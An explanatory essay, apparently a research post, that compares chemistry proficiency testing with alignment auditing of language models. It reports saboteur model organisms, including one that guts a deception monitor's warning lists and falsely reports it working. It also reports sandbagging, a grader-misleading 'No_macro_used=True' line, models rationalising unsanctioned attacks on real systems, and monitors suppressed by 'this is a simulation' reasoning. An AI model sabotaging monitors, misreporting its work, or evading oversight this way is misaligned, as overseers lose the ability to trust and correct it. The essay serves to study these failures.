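None of the tools helped any of the agents, and two of them made Gemini clearly worse. The tools didn't help Opus with Qwen either. Allowing more or fewer tool calls made no difference, nor did having Claude Fable 5 spend a night looking for better prompts and settings for each tool.

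The tools' output did affect Opus's answers. The natural-language autoencoder changed Opus's answer on 16% of the true claims and 10% of the false ones, mostly towards "this edit won't matter". Accuracy fell from 73% to 63% on true claims and rose from 74% to 81% on false ones.

A case about the video site Twitch shows how the tool could mislead. A user asked what goals streamers set, and Gemma looked up a channel called "xqc". Gemma had copied the name from the only place it appeared in the prompt, the default setting of an unrelated function. But xqc is also a famous streamer, and the autoencoder's text was about listing famous streamers. Opus wrongly concluded that changing the default would have no effect. Without the tool, Opus had leaned slightly towards the right answer.

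The autoencoder's text usually mentioned both the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, but hardly ever said that one caused the other. A judge model found an explicit causal statement for 3 of 479 true claims. Weaker hints appeared for 47% of true claims and 30% of false ones, but they added almost nothing to what an agent could learn from the conversation.

*Would this change your answer?* offers an explanation for the contrast with planted behaviours. If someone trains a model to keep a secret word, the word appears in the activations but not in the prompt, so an investigator can look for whatever doesn't belong. The cause of a natural mistake is usually an ordinary part of the prompt, so the same search would find nothing out of place.

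### The task changed as well as the sample

The agents in AuditBench and CHIVE had different tasks, so comparing their results doesn't by itself show that planted behaviours make tools look better than they are, as a fresh spike does for a weak solvent. In AuditBench, the agent has to find the hidden behaviour. With CHIVE, the agent already knows the behaviour and a possible cause, and has to decide whether the cause is real. A tool that shows what a model is representing could help a lot with finding a behaviour and very little with testing a cause.

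The hidden-rule models of Zhong and colleagues suggest that a tool's usefulness depends a good deal on the task. The rules were planted, but the agent had to predict the model's decisions, which is closer to CHIVE's task. Sparse autoencoders and the logit lens gave no reliable benefit there either, so a tool can fail at prediction even when the behaviour is planted.

The agents also could only read the model's internals, not change them. The researchers ruled out steering and other interventions because changing the activations would come close to running the experiment that determines the right answer. That rule is fair for this test, but it limits the result to tools that read activations. We also don't know how well a perfect tool would do, since some effects may be impossible to predict without running the edit.

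A strong baseline is a less convincing explanation for the tools' failure to help. A further test on Qwen3-8B with written reasoning used only the 933 claims on which the agent was unsure without a tool. The baseline fell from 0.87 to 0.78, which left more room for improvement, but still no tool helped.

Researchers could separate the two explanations by giving agents CHIVE's task with planted behaviours. An AuditBench model, for example, voices doubts about AI regulation when a specific law comes up, so one claim might be that it would stop if the user didn't name the law. If the tools helped with such claims, they probably failed on CHIVE because its behaviours arose naturally. If they didn't help, the task itself would be the likely reason. Until someone runs that experiment, CHIVE supports only the narrower conclusion that a tool's success at uncovering planted behaviours is no evidence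 that it can identify which part of a prompt caused an ordinary mistake.

### Why Claude answered in Russian

A developer who notices strange behaviour also wants to know where in training it came from. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 answered some English prompts in other languages. In this natural case, the researchers could check the proposed origin of the behaviour against a record.

One of the prompts that got a Russian reply mentioned vodka, a seemingly obvious cause. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed "vodka" to "champagne", and the model still replied in Russian. They also found "Russian" in the natural-language autoencoder's text at tokens before the word "vodka".

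They then examined five conversations in which the model had switched to Russian, Chinese, Korean, Arabic or Spanish, and counted how often the tool's text mentioned each language. In all five, the text named the right language well before the model began writing in it. It hardly mentioned other foreign languages, so the tool wasn't just naming languages indiscriminately.

The idea of a foreign user often appeared before the prompt contained any plausible clue, as if the model had learned to look through English text for signs of another native language. This led Fraser-Taliente and colleagues to suspect the training examples that paired translated prompts with untranslated replies.

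Finding those examples doesn't prove they caused the switching. To prove that, someone would have to remove them, retrain the model and see whether the switching stops.

It is also unclear how much the tool contributed. *Would this change your answer?* reports a test in which two older Claude models were given a description of the behaviour, without any tool output, and asked for the five most likely causes. Opus 4.1 put the mismatched training data first in nine of ten attempts and among its first three guesses in all ten. Opus 4.5 put it first in three attempts and among its first three guesses in six. In the three other cases taken from the autoencoder study, the published cause was among the first three guesses at least 80% of the time.

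People who already knew the causes wrote those descriptions, which may have made guessing easier. An auditor with five guesses must still decide which to pursue, and the autoencoder's output gave a reason to look at the training data first. But natural cases need a no-tool baseline as much as planted ones do, and on this evidence a good guess would often have led to the same search.

### What a collection of natural cases would need

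A handful of cases is too few to test a tool. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report another case, in which Opus 4.6 kept giving 48 as the answer to a maths problem although its working led to 24. They traced the error to a wrong answer in the training data, but they had suspected this cause before they used the tool.

Somebody would have to establish the cause of each case without using the tool under test. Published successes are unsuitable because researchers write up the cases where a tool pointed towards the right cause and may never notice the ones where it didn't. CHIVE avoids this problem because it finds behaviours from the replies alone and tests causes by editing prompts. Its investigations of five open models are public, so a rough collection of cases already exists.

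CHIVE shows which part of a prompt triggers a behaviour but not where in training the behaviour came from. The language-switching case has a cause in the training data, but outsiders have neither the data nor the model's weights. Researchers could look for both the prompt cause and the training cause in an open model with public training data, such as OLMo. They could run CHIVE on it, search the data for likely sources of a behaviour, and retrain the model without them. Szablewski and colleagues have already repeated one stage of OLMo's training, so this is feasible at least for small models. The retrained model would also be a good blank, because its training data would differ from the natural sample's in little besides the suspect examples.

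Detecting rare behaviours would take far more computing. CHIVE considers only behaviours that occur in at least 30% of replies, and it counts a claim as true only if there is a change of 50 points. A model with a concealed goal might act on it in one reply in a hundred, or fewer. To have a 95% chance of seeing such a behaviour once, a researcher needs about 300 replies to each prompt, ten times as many as CHIVE collects.

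The samples also have to last. Miller and colleagues advise laboratories to keep portions of their patient samples for testing future procedures. For a language model, that means storing the weights, the prompts and the exact settings that produced the behaviour. In one experiment by Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, Opus 4.6 gave even numbers because the prompt said that they earned a reward. The experiment did not work through Anthropic's public interface, apparently because of differences in how it generates text. Natural faults also tend to disappear because developers fix them. If a company corrects the training data and deletes the early version of the model, nobody may be able to recreate the sample.

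## Blind tests and comparisons between laboratories

When a laboratory checks itself with blanks, spikes and certified materials, its staff know what the result should be. They may also overlook the same mistake for years because nobody outside the laboratory repeats their work. Chemists therefore use *proficiency tests*, in which an organiser sends portions of one material to many laboratories and keeps the right answer secret until they have all reported. The closest equivalent in interpretability is the *auditing game*, in which people or AI agents investigate a model without knowing what somebody planted in it.

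### One material, many laboratories

Thompson, Ellison and Wood (2006), in *The International Harmonized Protocol for the proficiency testing of analytical chemistry laboratories*, set out how to run such a test. The organiser mixes a batch until all portions are practically the same and sends them out with a deadline. Each laboratory has to use its routine method. It can't correct or withdraw a result afterwards, because mistakes in calculating and copying figures count too. The organiser then turns each result $x$ into a *z-score*,

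$$z = \frac{x - x_a}{\sigma_p}$$

where $x_a$ is the assigned value, the organiser's best estimate of the true amount, and $\sigma_p$ is the standard deviation that the organiser considers good enough for the purpose. A score between −2 and 2 is acceptable. A score below −3 or above 3 means that the laboratory should find the cause and fix it. Even a laboratory that works exactly to the required standard will score between 2 and 3, in one direction or the other, about one time in 20, so a single such score is no reason to worry.

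*A novel proficiency test to assess the animal diagnostic investigation process* (Tkachenko, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes a test in which the US Food and Drug Administration sent veterinary laboratories cow's liver containing 16.35 micrograms of lead per gram. Food laboratories often calculate $\sigma_p$ with a standard formula, which gives about 1.7 here. With that value, a result of 15 would score −0.8, and a result of 11 would score −3.1, which calls for action. The organisers still accepted 11. That seems reasonable, because the laboratories only had to recognise lead poisoning, and toxicologists worry about anything above roughly 5 micrograms per gram.

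Some organisers set $\sigma_p$ to the spread of the participants' own results. Thompson and colleagues advise against this because about 95% of the laboratories will then pass, however bad they all are.

The assigned value can come from a reference laboratory, a certified material or a weighed spike, but most often it is the consensus of the participants. The consensus usually agrees well with more reliable values. If most laboratories share a biased method, though, the consensus can be biased too, and the few laboratories with correct results then get bad scores. With fewer than about 15 participants, the consensus is also too uncertain to be of much use.

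### Samples that nobody has announced

Laboratories usually know which samples are tests. According to Tkachenko and colleagues, some reportedly stop all other work, recalibrate their instruments, prepare fresh standards and retrain staff before they open the package. Laboratories may also measure a test sample several times and report the average, but measure a customer's sample only once. Averaging four readings halves the random scatter, so the test score reflects more precise measurements than customers get.

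In *Evaluation of Blood Lead Proficiency Testing*, Parsons, Reilly and colleagues (2001) compared how laboratories performed on open and blind tests. They disguised blood with known lead levels as ordinary patient specimens and had it sent to up to 42 certified laboratories, which also received the same blood openly as test samples. A result was acceptable if it was within 4 micrograms per decilitre or 10% of the target, whichever was greater. The laboratories got 4.5% of the declared samples wrong and 17.7% of the disguised ones. In the first phase, 7 of 22 laboratories passed on the declared samples but would have failed on the disguised ones.

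Parsons and colleagues consider most of these differences too small to matter to patients. But anyone who used the declared results to estimate the error rate in routine work would have been wrong by a factor of four.

EPA's *National Lead Laboratory Accreditation Program* (2001) describes a similar experiment with dust and paint. EPA calls a test *single-blind* if the laboratory knows which samples are tests but not what they contain, and *double-blind* if it doesn't know that a test is under way. For the double-blind test, twelve customers slipped test samples into their normal shipments. All the laboratories had recently passed a declared round with samples from the same batches, yet about 11% of the results for the disguised samples fell outside the limits of that round. The failures came from a few laboratories. Each laboratory had also analysed only one sample of each type in the declared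 round, so it had fewer chances to fail then.

Auditing games so far have mostly been single-blind. The auditors don't know the answer, but they know they are being tested, so they may search harder than they would in a routine audit.

### Looking for an unknown poison

Most proficiency tests also make the task easier by telling the laboratory which substance to measure, but Tkachenko and colleagues' test did not. Fourteen laboratories received a description of calves that had stumbled, had seizures and died, an image of brain tissue, and frozen samples of brain and liver. They had to name three possible causes before reporting any chemical results, and then decide what to measure.

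Thirteen of the fourteen laboratories correctly diagnosed lead poisoning. The other also suspected lead, but it had technical problems and sent the analysis to a subcontractor, who found almost none, so the laboratory ruled lead out. An investigation can fail because of a bad measurement even when the reasoning is sound, just as an AuditBench agent can fail even when its tool has found the evidence.

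This is the closest laboratory parallel to an auditing game, although the source does not make this comparison. Veterinary toxicologists know the common poisons, their symptoms and roughly how much of each is dangerous, while someone who audits a language model has no such list.

### Four teams and a model with a hidden objective

The first blind auditing game was published in March 2025, in Anthropic's *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*. The planted behaviour was exploiting flaws in *reward models*, AI systems that imitate human judgement to score a chatbot's replies during training. The researchers invented 52 flaws, such as giving high scores to any recipe with chocolate in it. They trained Claude 3.5 Haiku on documents describing all 52 and then trained it to exploit 47.

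The researchers used the other five to check the spike. The model exploited those too, along with new flaws that the researchers mentioned only during testing. It had therefore learned a general objective, to do whatever it believed reward models score highly, and not just 47 separate habits. The researchers also trained it never to admit this objective.

Four teams then investigated the model without knowing how it had been trained. After open exploration, the organisers told each team about one of the 52 behaviours and asked for its cause and for other behaviours with the same cause. Three teams succeeded. The teams had different levels of access to the model and its training data, and the team that failed was the only one without the training data. The others had found the small set of documents that described the flaws, which gave them most of the answer.

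Four teams are too few to show that access to the training data was decisive. If one team was going to fail for an unrelated reason, there was a one-in-four chance that it would be the team without the data. Anthropic advises against drawing strong conclusions from the teams' relative performance, and adds that real training data may contain no small subset that explains what is wrong with a model.

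On the fastest team, a single researcher used a sparse autoencoder to find the documents in 90 minutes. The researcher gave the model the sentence "The assistant is an AI model with potentially concerning behaviors" and went through the active features until one led to training text about reward models. The researchers later found the documents just as well with an ordinary search of the training data for text similar in meaning to the same sentence. This search was in effect a no-tool baseline, and it removed most of the evidence that the autoencoder had extracted hidden knowledge from the model.

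The autoencoder did better in a case where the search failed. When the model put chocolate in an omelette, searching the data with the recipe returned only other recipes. Some of the features active while the model wrote the recipe were about flaws in reward models, and switching these on and off showed that they helped cause the model to add chocolate. This is good evidence that the autoencoder can find things the search misses, although it comes from one model that was trained on a great many documents about its own objective.

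People can play such a game only once, because afterwards they know the answer. In Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, AI agents played it repeatedly, each time from the same starting point. A single agent with chat, data search and interpretability tools solved it in 13% of attempts. It often failed because it stuck to an early idea. Running many agents in parallel and combining their findings raised the success rate to 42%. The researchers had developed the agent on this game, so it might do worse on a new one.

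Auditors did less well in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), where a team with access to model internals could not reliably tell which of five models were deliberately underperforming.

### Expecting to find something

All four of Anthropic's teams investigated a model with a hidden objective, so the exercise could not measure false alarms. False alarms can be common, as they were in a 2023 proficiency test for firearms examiners that Scurich and Albright (2026) examine in *Assessing the foundations of forensic identification evidence*. Examiners had to decide whether any of four bullets came from the same gun as a reference bullet, and none did. One was easy to rule out because it came from a different type of gun. On the other three, examiners wrongly declared a match in 161 of 840 comparisons, or 19.2%.

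Error rates on that provider's tests are usually 1% or less. Some of the examiners later explained that they had assumed there must be a match. Auditors in a game may make the same assumption, and when they have ten guesses to hand in, as in AuditBench, they have little reason to report that a model seems fine. A game needs blanks as well as models with planted behaviors, and the auditors must not know how many there are of each.

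The scoring of the firearms test was also a problem. Nearly half the answers on the three harder bullets were "inconclusive", and the provider counted these as correct because they were the most common response. An examiner could therefore answer "inconclusive" on all three and still get full marks, even though the bullets had certainly come from a different gun. Scurich and Albright recommend that examiners give their confidence in each answer, so that the organiser can use every answer.

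In the only study of second opinions, the odds that a second examiner would disagree with the first were five times higher if the second didn't know the first one's conclusion. An audit team that shows its findings to a colleague for confirmation is therefore likely to get too much agreement.

### Three saboteurs and two benign models

Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, ran a game with blanks to test whether Anthropic's pre-release audit would detect a model that tries to harm the company from within. The models they used were much closer to the frontier than Claude 3.5 Haiku.

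One of the two benign models was a version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 with extra knowledge of Anthropic's internal work, and the other four models came from it. The second benign model had additional training on documents about Claude's intended character. To make the three saboteurs, the researchers instructed the starting model to sabotage real internal tasks, removed the instruction and the model's private reasoning from the transcripts, and trained on what remained. Two saboteurs came from instructions to cause subtle damage, and the third came from an instruction to cause as much damage as possible. One of the subtle saboteurs was also given invented documents in which Claude turns against Anthropic after seeing it violate safety rules.

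The researchers checked the spike on tasks left out of training. A judge model found no blatant sabotage by the benign models but some by every saboteur, including the supposedly subtle ones. All five models had about the same general ability. On other people's coding tasks, the two subtle saboteurs committed blatant sabotage less than 1% of the time, so an auditor who tested only ordinary use could easily have missed it.

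In the game itself, the program Petri put the models through prepared scenarios, using the settings of a real audit. It produced about 2,100 transcripts from some 700 starting instructions. Sam Bowman, who does the same job in Anthropic's real audits, then had two hours to decide which models were saboteurs. He classified all five models correctly, putting the chance of sabotage above 97% for each saboteur and below 50% for each benign model.

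One transcript shows the kind of sabotage he was looking for. A user asks a saboteur model to repair a crashing program that monitors AI outputs for signs of deception. The model empties the program's lists of warning signs and reports that the monitor works again.

Without Bowman, the audit would have caught only one of the three. Petri's overall report described sabotage only by the most destructive model, and the other two had average scores no higher than those of the benign models. The summaries of individual transcripts almost always mentioned the sabotage, but the program lost this information when it combined thousands of them. Suppose 2,000 transcripts score an average of 2 for bad behaviour. If 20 of them contain blatant sabotage and score 10 instead, the average rises only to 2.08.

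The two benign models used as blanks raised the background that sabotage had to exceed, because both misbehaved more than Anthropic's released Claude models, in scattered and erratic ways. Treutlein and colleagues point out that the automated scores would have exposed all three saboteurs if they had been compared with the released Sonnet 4.5. But the two benign models would have looked suspicious in that comparison too, so the scores might have reflected the side effects of extra training. Using blanks with training similar to the saboteurs' was the better test, even though it made the automated audit look worse.

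Nobody had trained these saboteur models to hide. Some stated their intentions in their reasoning, and others revealed them when the auditing program supplied the first words of their reply. If a model damaged work only through plausible mistakes, no single transcript would reveal the sabotage, and a model that detected the test could behave well during it. The audit relied on what the models wrote and did, not on their activations, so its success is not evidence that any white-box tool works.

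### How much three out of three proves

Suppose the audit misses a share $m$ of overt saboteurs like these. The chance that it catches three in a row is $(1-m)^3$. To find the highest miss rate that is still compatible with the result at 95% confidence, set this chance to 5%:

$$(1-m)^3 = 0.05, \qquad m = 1 - 0.05^{1/3} \approx 0.63$$

An audit that misses 63% of such saboteurs would still catch all three one time in twenty, so the result rules out only a very bad audit. The same calculation for the two benign models gives an upper bound of about 78% on the false alarm rate.

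Getting all five right is still better evidence than either bound suggests, because someone tossing a coin for each model would do so only once in 32 attempts on average. The game shows that the auditor could tell saboteurs from benign models, but not how often he would fail.

The auditor would have to catch 29 saboteurs without a miss to bring the bound on the miss rate down to 10%, and 59 to bring it down to 5%. The saboteurs would all have to be different, since auditing one of them 29 times would mainly show how recognisable that model is. The three in this game also shared a starting model and similar training data, so even the 63% bound applies only to saboteurs produced in much the same way.

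The automated audit did poorly, with one catch in three, but that result is little help in estimating its usual rate. The weakness is still convincing because the researchers could see in the transcripts how the evidence disappeared.

### When two analysts disagree

The organisers of an auditing game can settle a dispute by revealing what they planted, but researchers studying how an ordinary network works have no known answer to check against. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) describes two peer-reviewed studies, by Chughtai and colleagues (2023) and Stander and colleagues (2024), that gave contradictory accounts of the same mechanism in a neural network. A third study, by Wu and colleagues (2025), found that each was partly right, but that their methods differed too much to compare their results directly.

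Small choices of method can easily produce such a conflict. In *activation patching*, a researcher spoils a prompt so that the model no longer gives the right answer. The researcher then restores one component's activation from the original prompt and measures how far the answer recovers. For component $k$, the effect is

$$\Delta_F(k) = F\bigl(M^{(k)}_{\text{patched}}(x_{\text{corr}})\bigr) - F\bigl(M(x_{\text{corr}})\bigr)$$

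where $M$ is the model, $x_{\text{corr}}$ is the spoiled prompt and $F$ is a measure of success. Lan and colleagues note that the choice of $F$ can change which component seems most important.

Two researchers can do the same experiment correctly and disagree about which component matters more, because they measure different quantities. In an invented example, a model chooses between a right and a wrong token and gives each a raw score of 0 on the spoiled prompt, so each has a probability of 50%. Restoring component A raises both scores to 2. Restoring component B raises only the right token's score, to 1. A researcher who measures the right token's raw score will conclude that A matters more, because it adds 2 and B adds 1. A researcher who measures the right token's probability will conclude that B matters more, because B raises it to 73% and A leaves it at 50%.

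Lan and colleagues want the field to agree on minimum guidelines, such as testing every method on random baselines and reporting failures along with successes. They also propose a public platform where researchers can post replications and criticisms of published work at any time. Such a platform would probably have revealed the conflict sooner. But agreement on one method wouldn't show that the method is right, just as a consensus value in chemistry can be wrong when the laboratories share a bias.

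Outside reviewers have also started to disagree with developers about audits. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates frontier models, reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. Its main objection concerned the sensitivity of the alignment assessment, which had missed some minor misbehaviour and might have missed more. In laboratory terms, the two organisations disagreed about the assessment's limit of detection. More blind tests on planted models could at least narrow that disagreement.

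The UK's AI Security Institute has run its own tests on a developer's models. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) placed four models, including Claude Opus 4.1, in simulated work at an AI company to see whether they would sabotage safety research. Results from a second laboratory are valuable, but if they differed from Anthropic's, the cause could be the scenarios, the scoring or the people running the tests, and there is no assigned value to show which laboratory is closer to the truth.

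### What a trial of a tool would require

A proficiency test measures how well a laboratory performs, while a *collaborative trial* measures how well a method performs in different laboratories. IUPAC has separate rules for collaborative trials in Horwitz (1995), *Protocol for the Design, Conduct and Interpretation of Method-Performance Studies*. The seven-laboratory study of the pesticide method was such a trial. None of the interpretability studies here has had several independent teams apply one tool to the same models, so the design below is a suggestion.

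The organisers, who should not be the tool's developers, would prepare a set of models under code names. Some would carry planted behaviours of different kinds and strengths, and others would be blanks with similar training. *Extensive Evaluation of a Method for Quantitative Measurement of Aflatoxins* reports a trial of a test for fungal poisons in which the laboratories didn't know the concentrations, how many different concentrations there were, or how often each one occurred. Tkachenko and colleagues explain that an analyst who knows how many levels or repeats to expect can group similar results and spot the odd one out. For the same reason, auditors shouldn't know how many of their models are blanks or whether two models share a behaviour.

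The organisers would randomly choose which models each team investigates with the tool and which without it. A team can't examine the same model both ways, because it would remember what it had found. Some teams should therefore examine each model with the tool and others without it. To discourage teams from sharing findings, the organisers could give them slightly different sets of models and retire the models after each round.

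Teams would report a probability that each model carries a planted behaviour, and describe it, before a fixed deadline. If a tool also outputs a quantity, the organisers can use z-scores. Suppose a model flatters its users in 75% of relevant replies and the organisers allow a standard deviation of 5 points. A team that reports 62% gets

$$z = \frac{62 - 75}{5} = -2.6$$

which deserves a second look but isn't alarming on its own.

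The most useful result would be how much a tool's readings depend on who uses it. If one team's repeated readings of a model scatter with a standard deviation of 3 points, and the averages of different teams with one of 8, the total is

$$\sqrt{3^2 + 8^2} \approx 8.5$$

In this invented case, differences between teams account for 88% of the variance. A developer who tested the tool only in-house would see only the spread within one team, the 3, and would greatly overestimate the tool's precision. Running many copies of one AI agent has the same limitation, because the copies tend to work the same way and miss the same things. Agents from several companies would better approximate several laboratories.

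A comparison using a planted model needs only a few teams, since the organisers already know the answer. For a natural model, they would have to use the teams' consensus as the assigned value, and four teams would be too few. Thompson and colleagues advise organisers to add a warning to z-scores if the uncertainty of the assigned value exceeds about a third of $\sigma_p$. If the teams' results scatter by exactly $\sigma_p$, the average of four results has an uncertainty of half $\sigma_p$, and bringing it below a third takes at least ten teams.

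A developer would learn more about its routine audits from an undeclared test, though it would be harder to arrange. A small group inside the company could replace a model awaiting its normal audit with a version that carries a planted behaviour, and tell the auditors only after they had reported. The group would need a reliable way to stop the planted version from going into use, and it could run such tests only occasionally, or the auditors would start to expect them. Parsons and colleagues suggest that even occasional blind samples may discourage laboratories from treating test samples with special care.

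## Why a realistic test sample for a frontier model is hard to build

A blind test of a company's audit is only as good as the model the organisers plant. Ideally, that model would resemble a frontier model (one of the most capable of its time) that had developed a serious fault during ordinary training. Five things make such a model hard to build. Nobody has a confirmed natural case of the most feared behaviour to copy, researchers don't agree on what counts as deception, and training a behaviour into a model changes the rest of it. The finished model may also detect that it is being tested. Lastly, every new frontier model is a new matrix (the material to which a spike is added), and few people outside the company that made it can modify it.

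### Four incidents without a warning

In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which Claude models had broken into real outside systems during cybersecurity exercises. The models had been told in their prompts that there was no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected. In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software library, and 15 outside systems installed it. The models were trying to solve their exercises. Anthropic found no attempt to hide anything, but it judged the behaviour misaligned because the models explained away signs that the systems were real or never checked whether they had permission.

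Anthropic's pre-release audits had found milder forms of this behaviour, but nothing to suggest it could be this severe. The audits had never included a cybersecurity exercise that had no permitted solution and mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality, though the company has since added one. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its next models cites the incidents in raising the company's estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low".

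The search for further incidents also worked as a small recovery test. Anthropic's first search, of about 141,000 transcripts, missed a set that contained the fourth incident. A later search screened 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, and Claude then reviewed the 9.2 million that the screen flagged. This search found all four known incidents again and nothing else as serious. However, four out of four is compatible with a miss rate of up to 53%, by the same calculation as for the three saboteurs, and the searchers knew what those four incidents looked like.

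One of Anthropic's monitors, a language model that reads transcripts after the event, flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions. When the researchers removed Mythos 5's written reasoning and left the actions and their results, the monitor flagged about 50%. The reasoning had lowered the rate because it repeatedly described the environment as a simulation, and the monitor accepted that description. A chemist would call this a matrix effect that suppressed about 98% of the signal, though Anthropic doesn't use the term. Testing with a planted model that took the same actions without that reasoning would have made the monitor look far better than it was.

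### What the interpretability tools added

Anthropic wanted to know whether Mythos 5 believed its statements that the internet was simulated. The researchers read the model's reasoning, asked it questions at various points and edited the transcript to see how the model would continue. They also used two white-box tools: a natural-language autoencoder and the *template lens*, which measures how closely an activation resembles the average activation that comes before a given word in ordinary text.

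The lens gave high scores to words of doubt such as "perhaps" at 11.6% of the tokens in sentences that called the environment simulated, compared with 8.2% in a matched control. In 44 of the 234 actions (19%) where the model called the environment simulated, the autoencoder's text indicated that it was real. Anthropic calls this evidence weak because the autoencoder can invent details and the lens gives only single words. It trusts the model's written reasoning and answers to questions more, which researchers have more experience interpreting.

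Interpreting the 19% also requires a blank. A researcher could run the autoencoder on a model in a simulated exercise and count how often its text describes the environment as real. The 19% would mean very little if this happened in 15% of actions, but would be striking if it happened in only 1%.

Another of the results does have a comparison group, but probably a very small one. An internal research model was involved in one of the incidents, and Anthropic asked it 300 times whether it would continue if it knew for certain that its target was real. In 210 answers it said no and then carried on anyway. The autoencoder's text repeatedly described the model as rationalising in 10 of these, and in none of the answers where the model accepted that the target was real and stopped, but there seem to be only about 15 of those. If those were the whole comparison group, a rate of 10 in 210 would produce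 no such descriptions among them about half the time.

The same type of tool had done well on a planted behaviour. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave it to AI agents auditing a version of the model with the hidden objective of exploiting reward models. The agents could identify the objective without access to the training data, which they could not reliably do with earlier tools. But the autoencoder's text sometimes included the name of the invented study from the documents researchers had used to plant the objective. No document contained an instruction for Mythos 5 to doubt that it was in a simulation, so the autoencoder had no such ready-made phrase to find.

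### No specimen to copy

Nobody has a confirmed natural case of scheming in which a model secretly pursues its own aims over a long period. The four incidents don't provide one, since each model worked alone on the task it had, and Anthropic found no attempt to evade oversight. Collections of natural behaviour such as CHIVE's consist of more ordinary oddities. Anyone who plants scheming therefore has to imagine what it looks like.

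The lack of cases could mean that current models don't scheme or that nobody can detect it when they do. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) calls it "very unlikely" that its models have severe, unnoticed misalignment that affects their behaviour everywhere. It bases this partly on the company's experience with training processes deliberately designed to go wrong. This argument uses altered models to draw a conclusion about unaltered ones, so any difference between planted and natural behaviour also affects the risk estimate.

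Smaller cases of natural dishonesty do exist. During training, Claude Mythos Preview had to write a script without using macros, but it used one anyway and added the line "No_macro_used=True". The autoencoder's text described this line as a way to mislead a grader, although the model never wrote that this was its aim. Part of this case is easy to verify because the script contains both the macro and the false statement. Researchers could collect many such cases to build more realistic samples of petty dishonesty, but nobody knows whether a scheming model's internals would look similar.

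### One word for several behaviours

Unlike clothianidin, which is always the same molecule, "deception" covers behaviours that may have little in common. The false line about macros is a fairly clear case. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues describe a less clear one, in which Claude Opus 4.6 had to solve a sum with a calculation tool. The right answer was 491, but the researchers had rigged the tool to return 492. The model reported 491 and didn't mention the discrepancy, despite instructions to report results accurately.

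The autoencoder's text referred to deception at the token where the model gave its answer, but not before. The researchers concluded that the model had noticed the mismatch, rather than planned to deceive. Another method, which traces how features influence an output, suggested that the model had worked out the answer before it called the tool and relied mostly on that answer. A tool that reported "deception" here would accurately reflect the autoencoder's text but arguably misdescribe the model.

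Mythos 5 is harder still to classify. The researchers replayed the moment just before it committed to uploading the package and added signs that the systems were real. The model said the systems might be real in 88% of these replays, up from about 11%, but it acted outside the exercise in about 45% of replays with or without the signs. Only a direct statement that the host was on the public internet stopped the original plan every time, and even then the model looked for a simulated way to upload the package in 22% of replays. It may have been lying about what it believed or had no settled belief. Anthropic's researchers sometimes disagreed about what it means for a model to hold a belief.

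Chemists deal with some vague quantities by agreeing on a test, as they do with octane number. Researchers could define concealment in a similar way, as the difference between how often a model misbehaves when it seems unobserved and when it seems observed:

$$G = P(\text{misbehaves} \mid \text{unobserved}) - P(\text{misbehaves} \mid \text{observed})$$

If a model misbehaves in 45% of unobserved cases and 5% of observed ones, the gap $G$ is 40 points, and another laboratory with the same prompts can check that figure. But a model could get the same score either by reasoning about whether it will be caught or by reacting to a particular phrase in the prompt. Interpretability tools are supposed to tell these two causes apart, so an agreed test of behaviour can't replace a definition of the internal state.

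### Planting the cause instead of the behaviour

Fine-tuning can leave a readable trace throughout a model or damage its ability to hold a conversation. Researchers may be able to avoid some of these problems by changing the conditions that produce a behaviour. Integrated training does this on a small scale, and Anthropic describes two examples in much larger models.

In one experiment, the researchers took a copy of Mythos 5 from midway through reinforcement learning, the stage at which a model learns from scores on its own attempts. They trained the copy with more exercises that teach a model to respect limits, for instance by rewarding it for giving up when a task is impossible. A language model scored the models for biased reasoning from 1 (best) to 10. The average was 5.2 at the point where the versions split, 4.1 for the finished Mythos 5 and 2.8 for the copy.

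These two models share most of their history, and neither learned from documents about biased reasoning, so they are a more natural pair than a model organism and its parent. But both still show some biased reasoning, so neither is a blank. The exercises may not explain the whole difference between them, because Anthropic also penalised unnecessary questions in the version it released.

In the other example, Anthropic trained a version of Claude Opus 4.8 in environments that rewarded cheating. It then tested this version and eight ordinary Claude models in a simplified simulation of an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The altered version carried out the attack in 38% of runs, and the ordinary models never did. The attack seems to have come from a general habit of cheating.

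A behaviour that arises this way is probably closer to a natural one, but the researchers no longer control the result. They know what they changed in training and have to discover its effects, as a chemist who treated the soil would have to test the leaves. The model can still be a useful sample, but it no longer contains a known amount of what the tool is meant to detect.

### When the model recognises the test

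Unlike a reference material such as spinach leaf, a language model can often tell that it is being tested. In the incidents, the models behaved worse when they believed, or at least said, that nothing around them was real. The usual worry is the opposite, that a model will behave better in a test than in real use.

Anthropic ran into this problem when it rebuilt the exercise in a simulation. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1. In every harmful run, the model had expressed the belief that at least part of the situation was fake, and this time that was correct. In about a quarter of Mythos 5's harmful runs, it accepted that the systems were real but decided that the people were bots.

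These results could come from a model that would stop if the systems were real, or from one that calls any system fake when that suits the task. The real incident shows that Mythos 5 can do the second, but the simulation can't show how often. The newer models' better scores are also hard to interpret, because those models concluded less often that they were in a simulation. More encouragingly, they acted harmfully less often even when they did reach that conclusion. The rates are probably too high in any case, since the program that ran the simulation was trying to provoke misbehaviour.

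Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) examines an incident at the UK's AI Security Institute in which Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations in 9 of 43 runs. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026), Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues repeated the evaluation in simulation. Mythos 5 often attacked even in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. They found similar results in models from other companies. They advise evaluators to treat bad behaviour in a simulation as important evidence even when the model reasons that it is in one.

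That seems right for deciding whether a model has a problem, because otherwise any model's behaviour could be excused if the model said its surroundings were fake. It doesn't help estimate the rate of harmful behaviour in real use, which a reference sample would need.

### Measuring suspicion without knowing the truth

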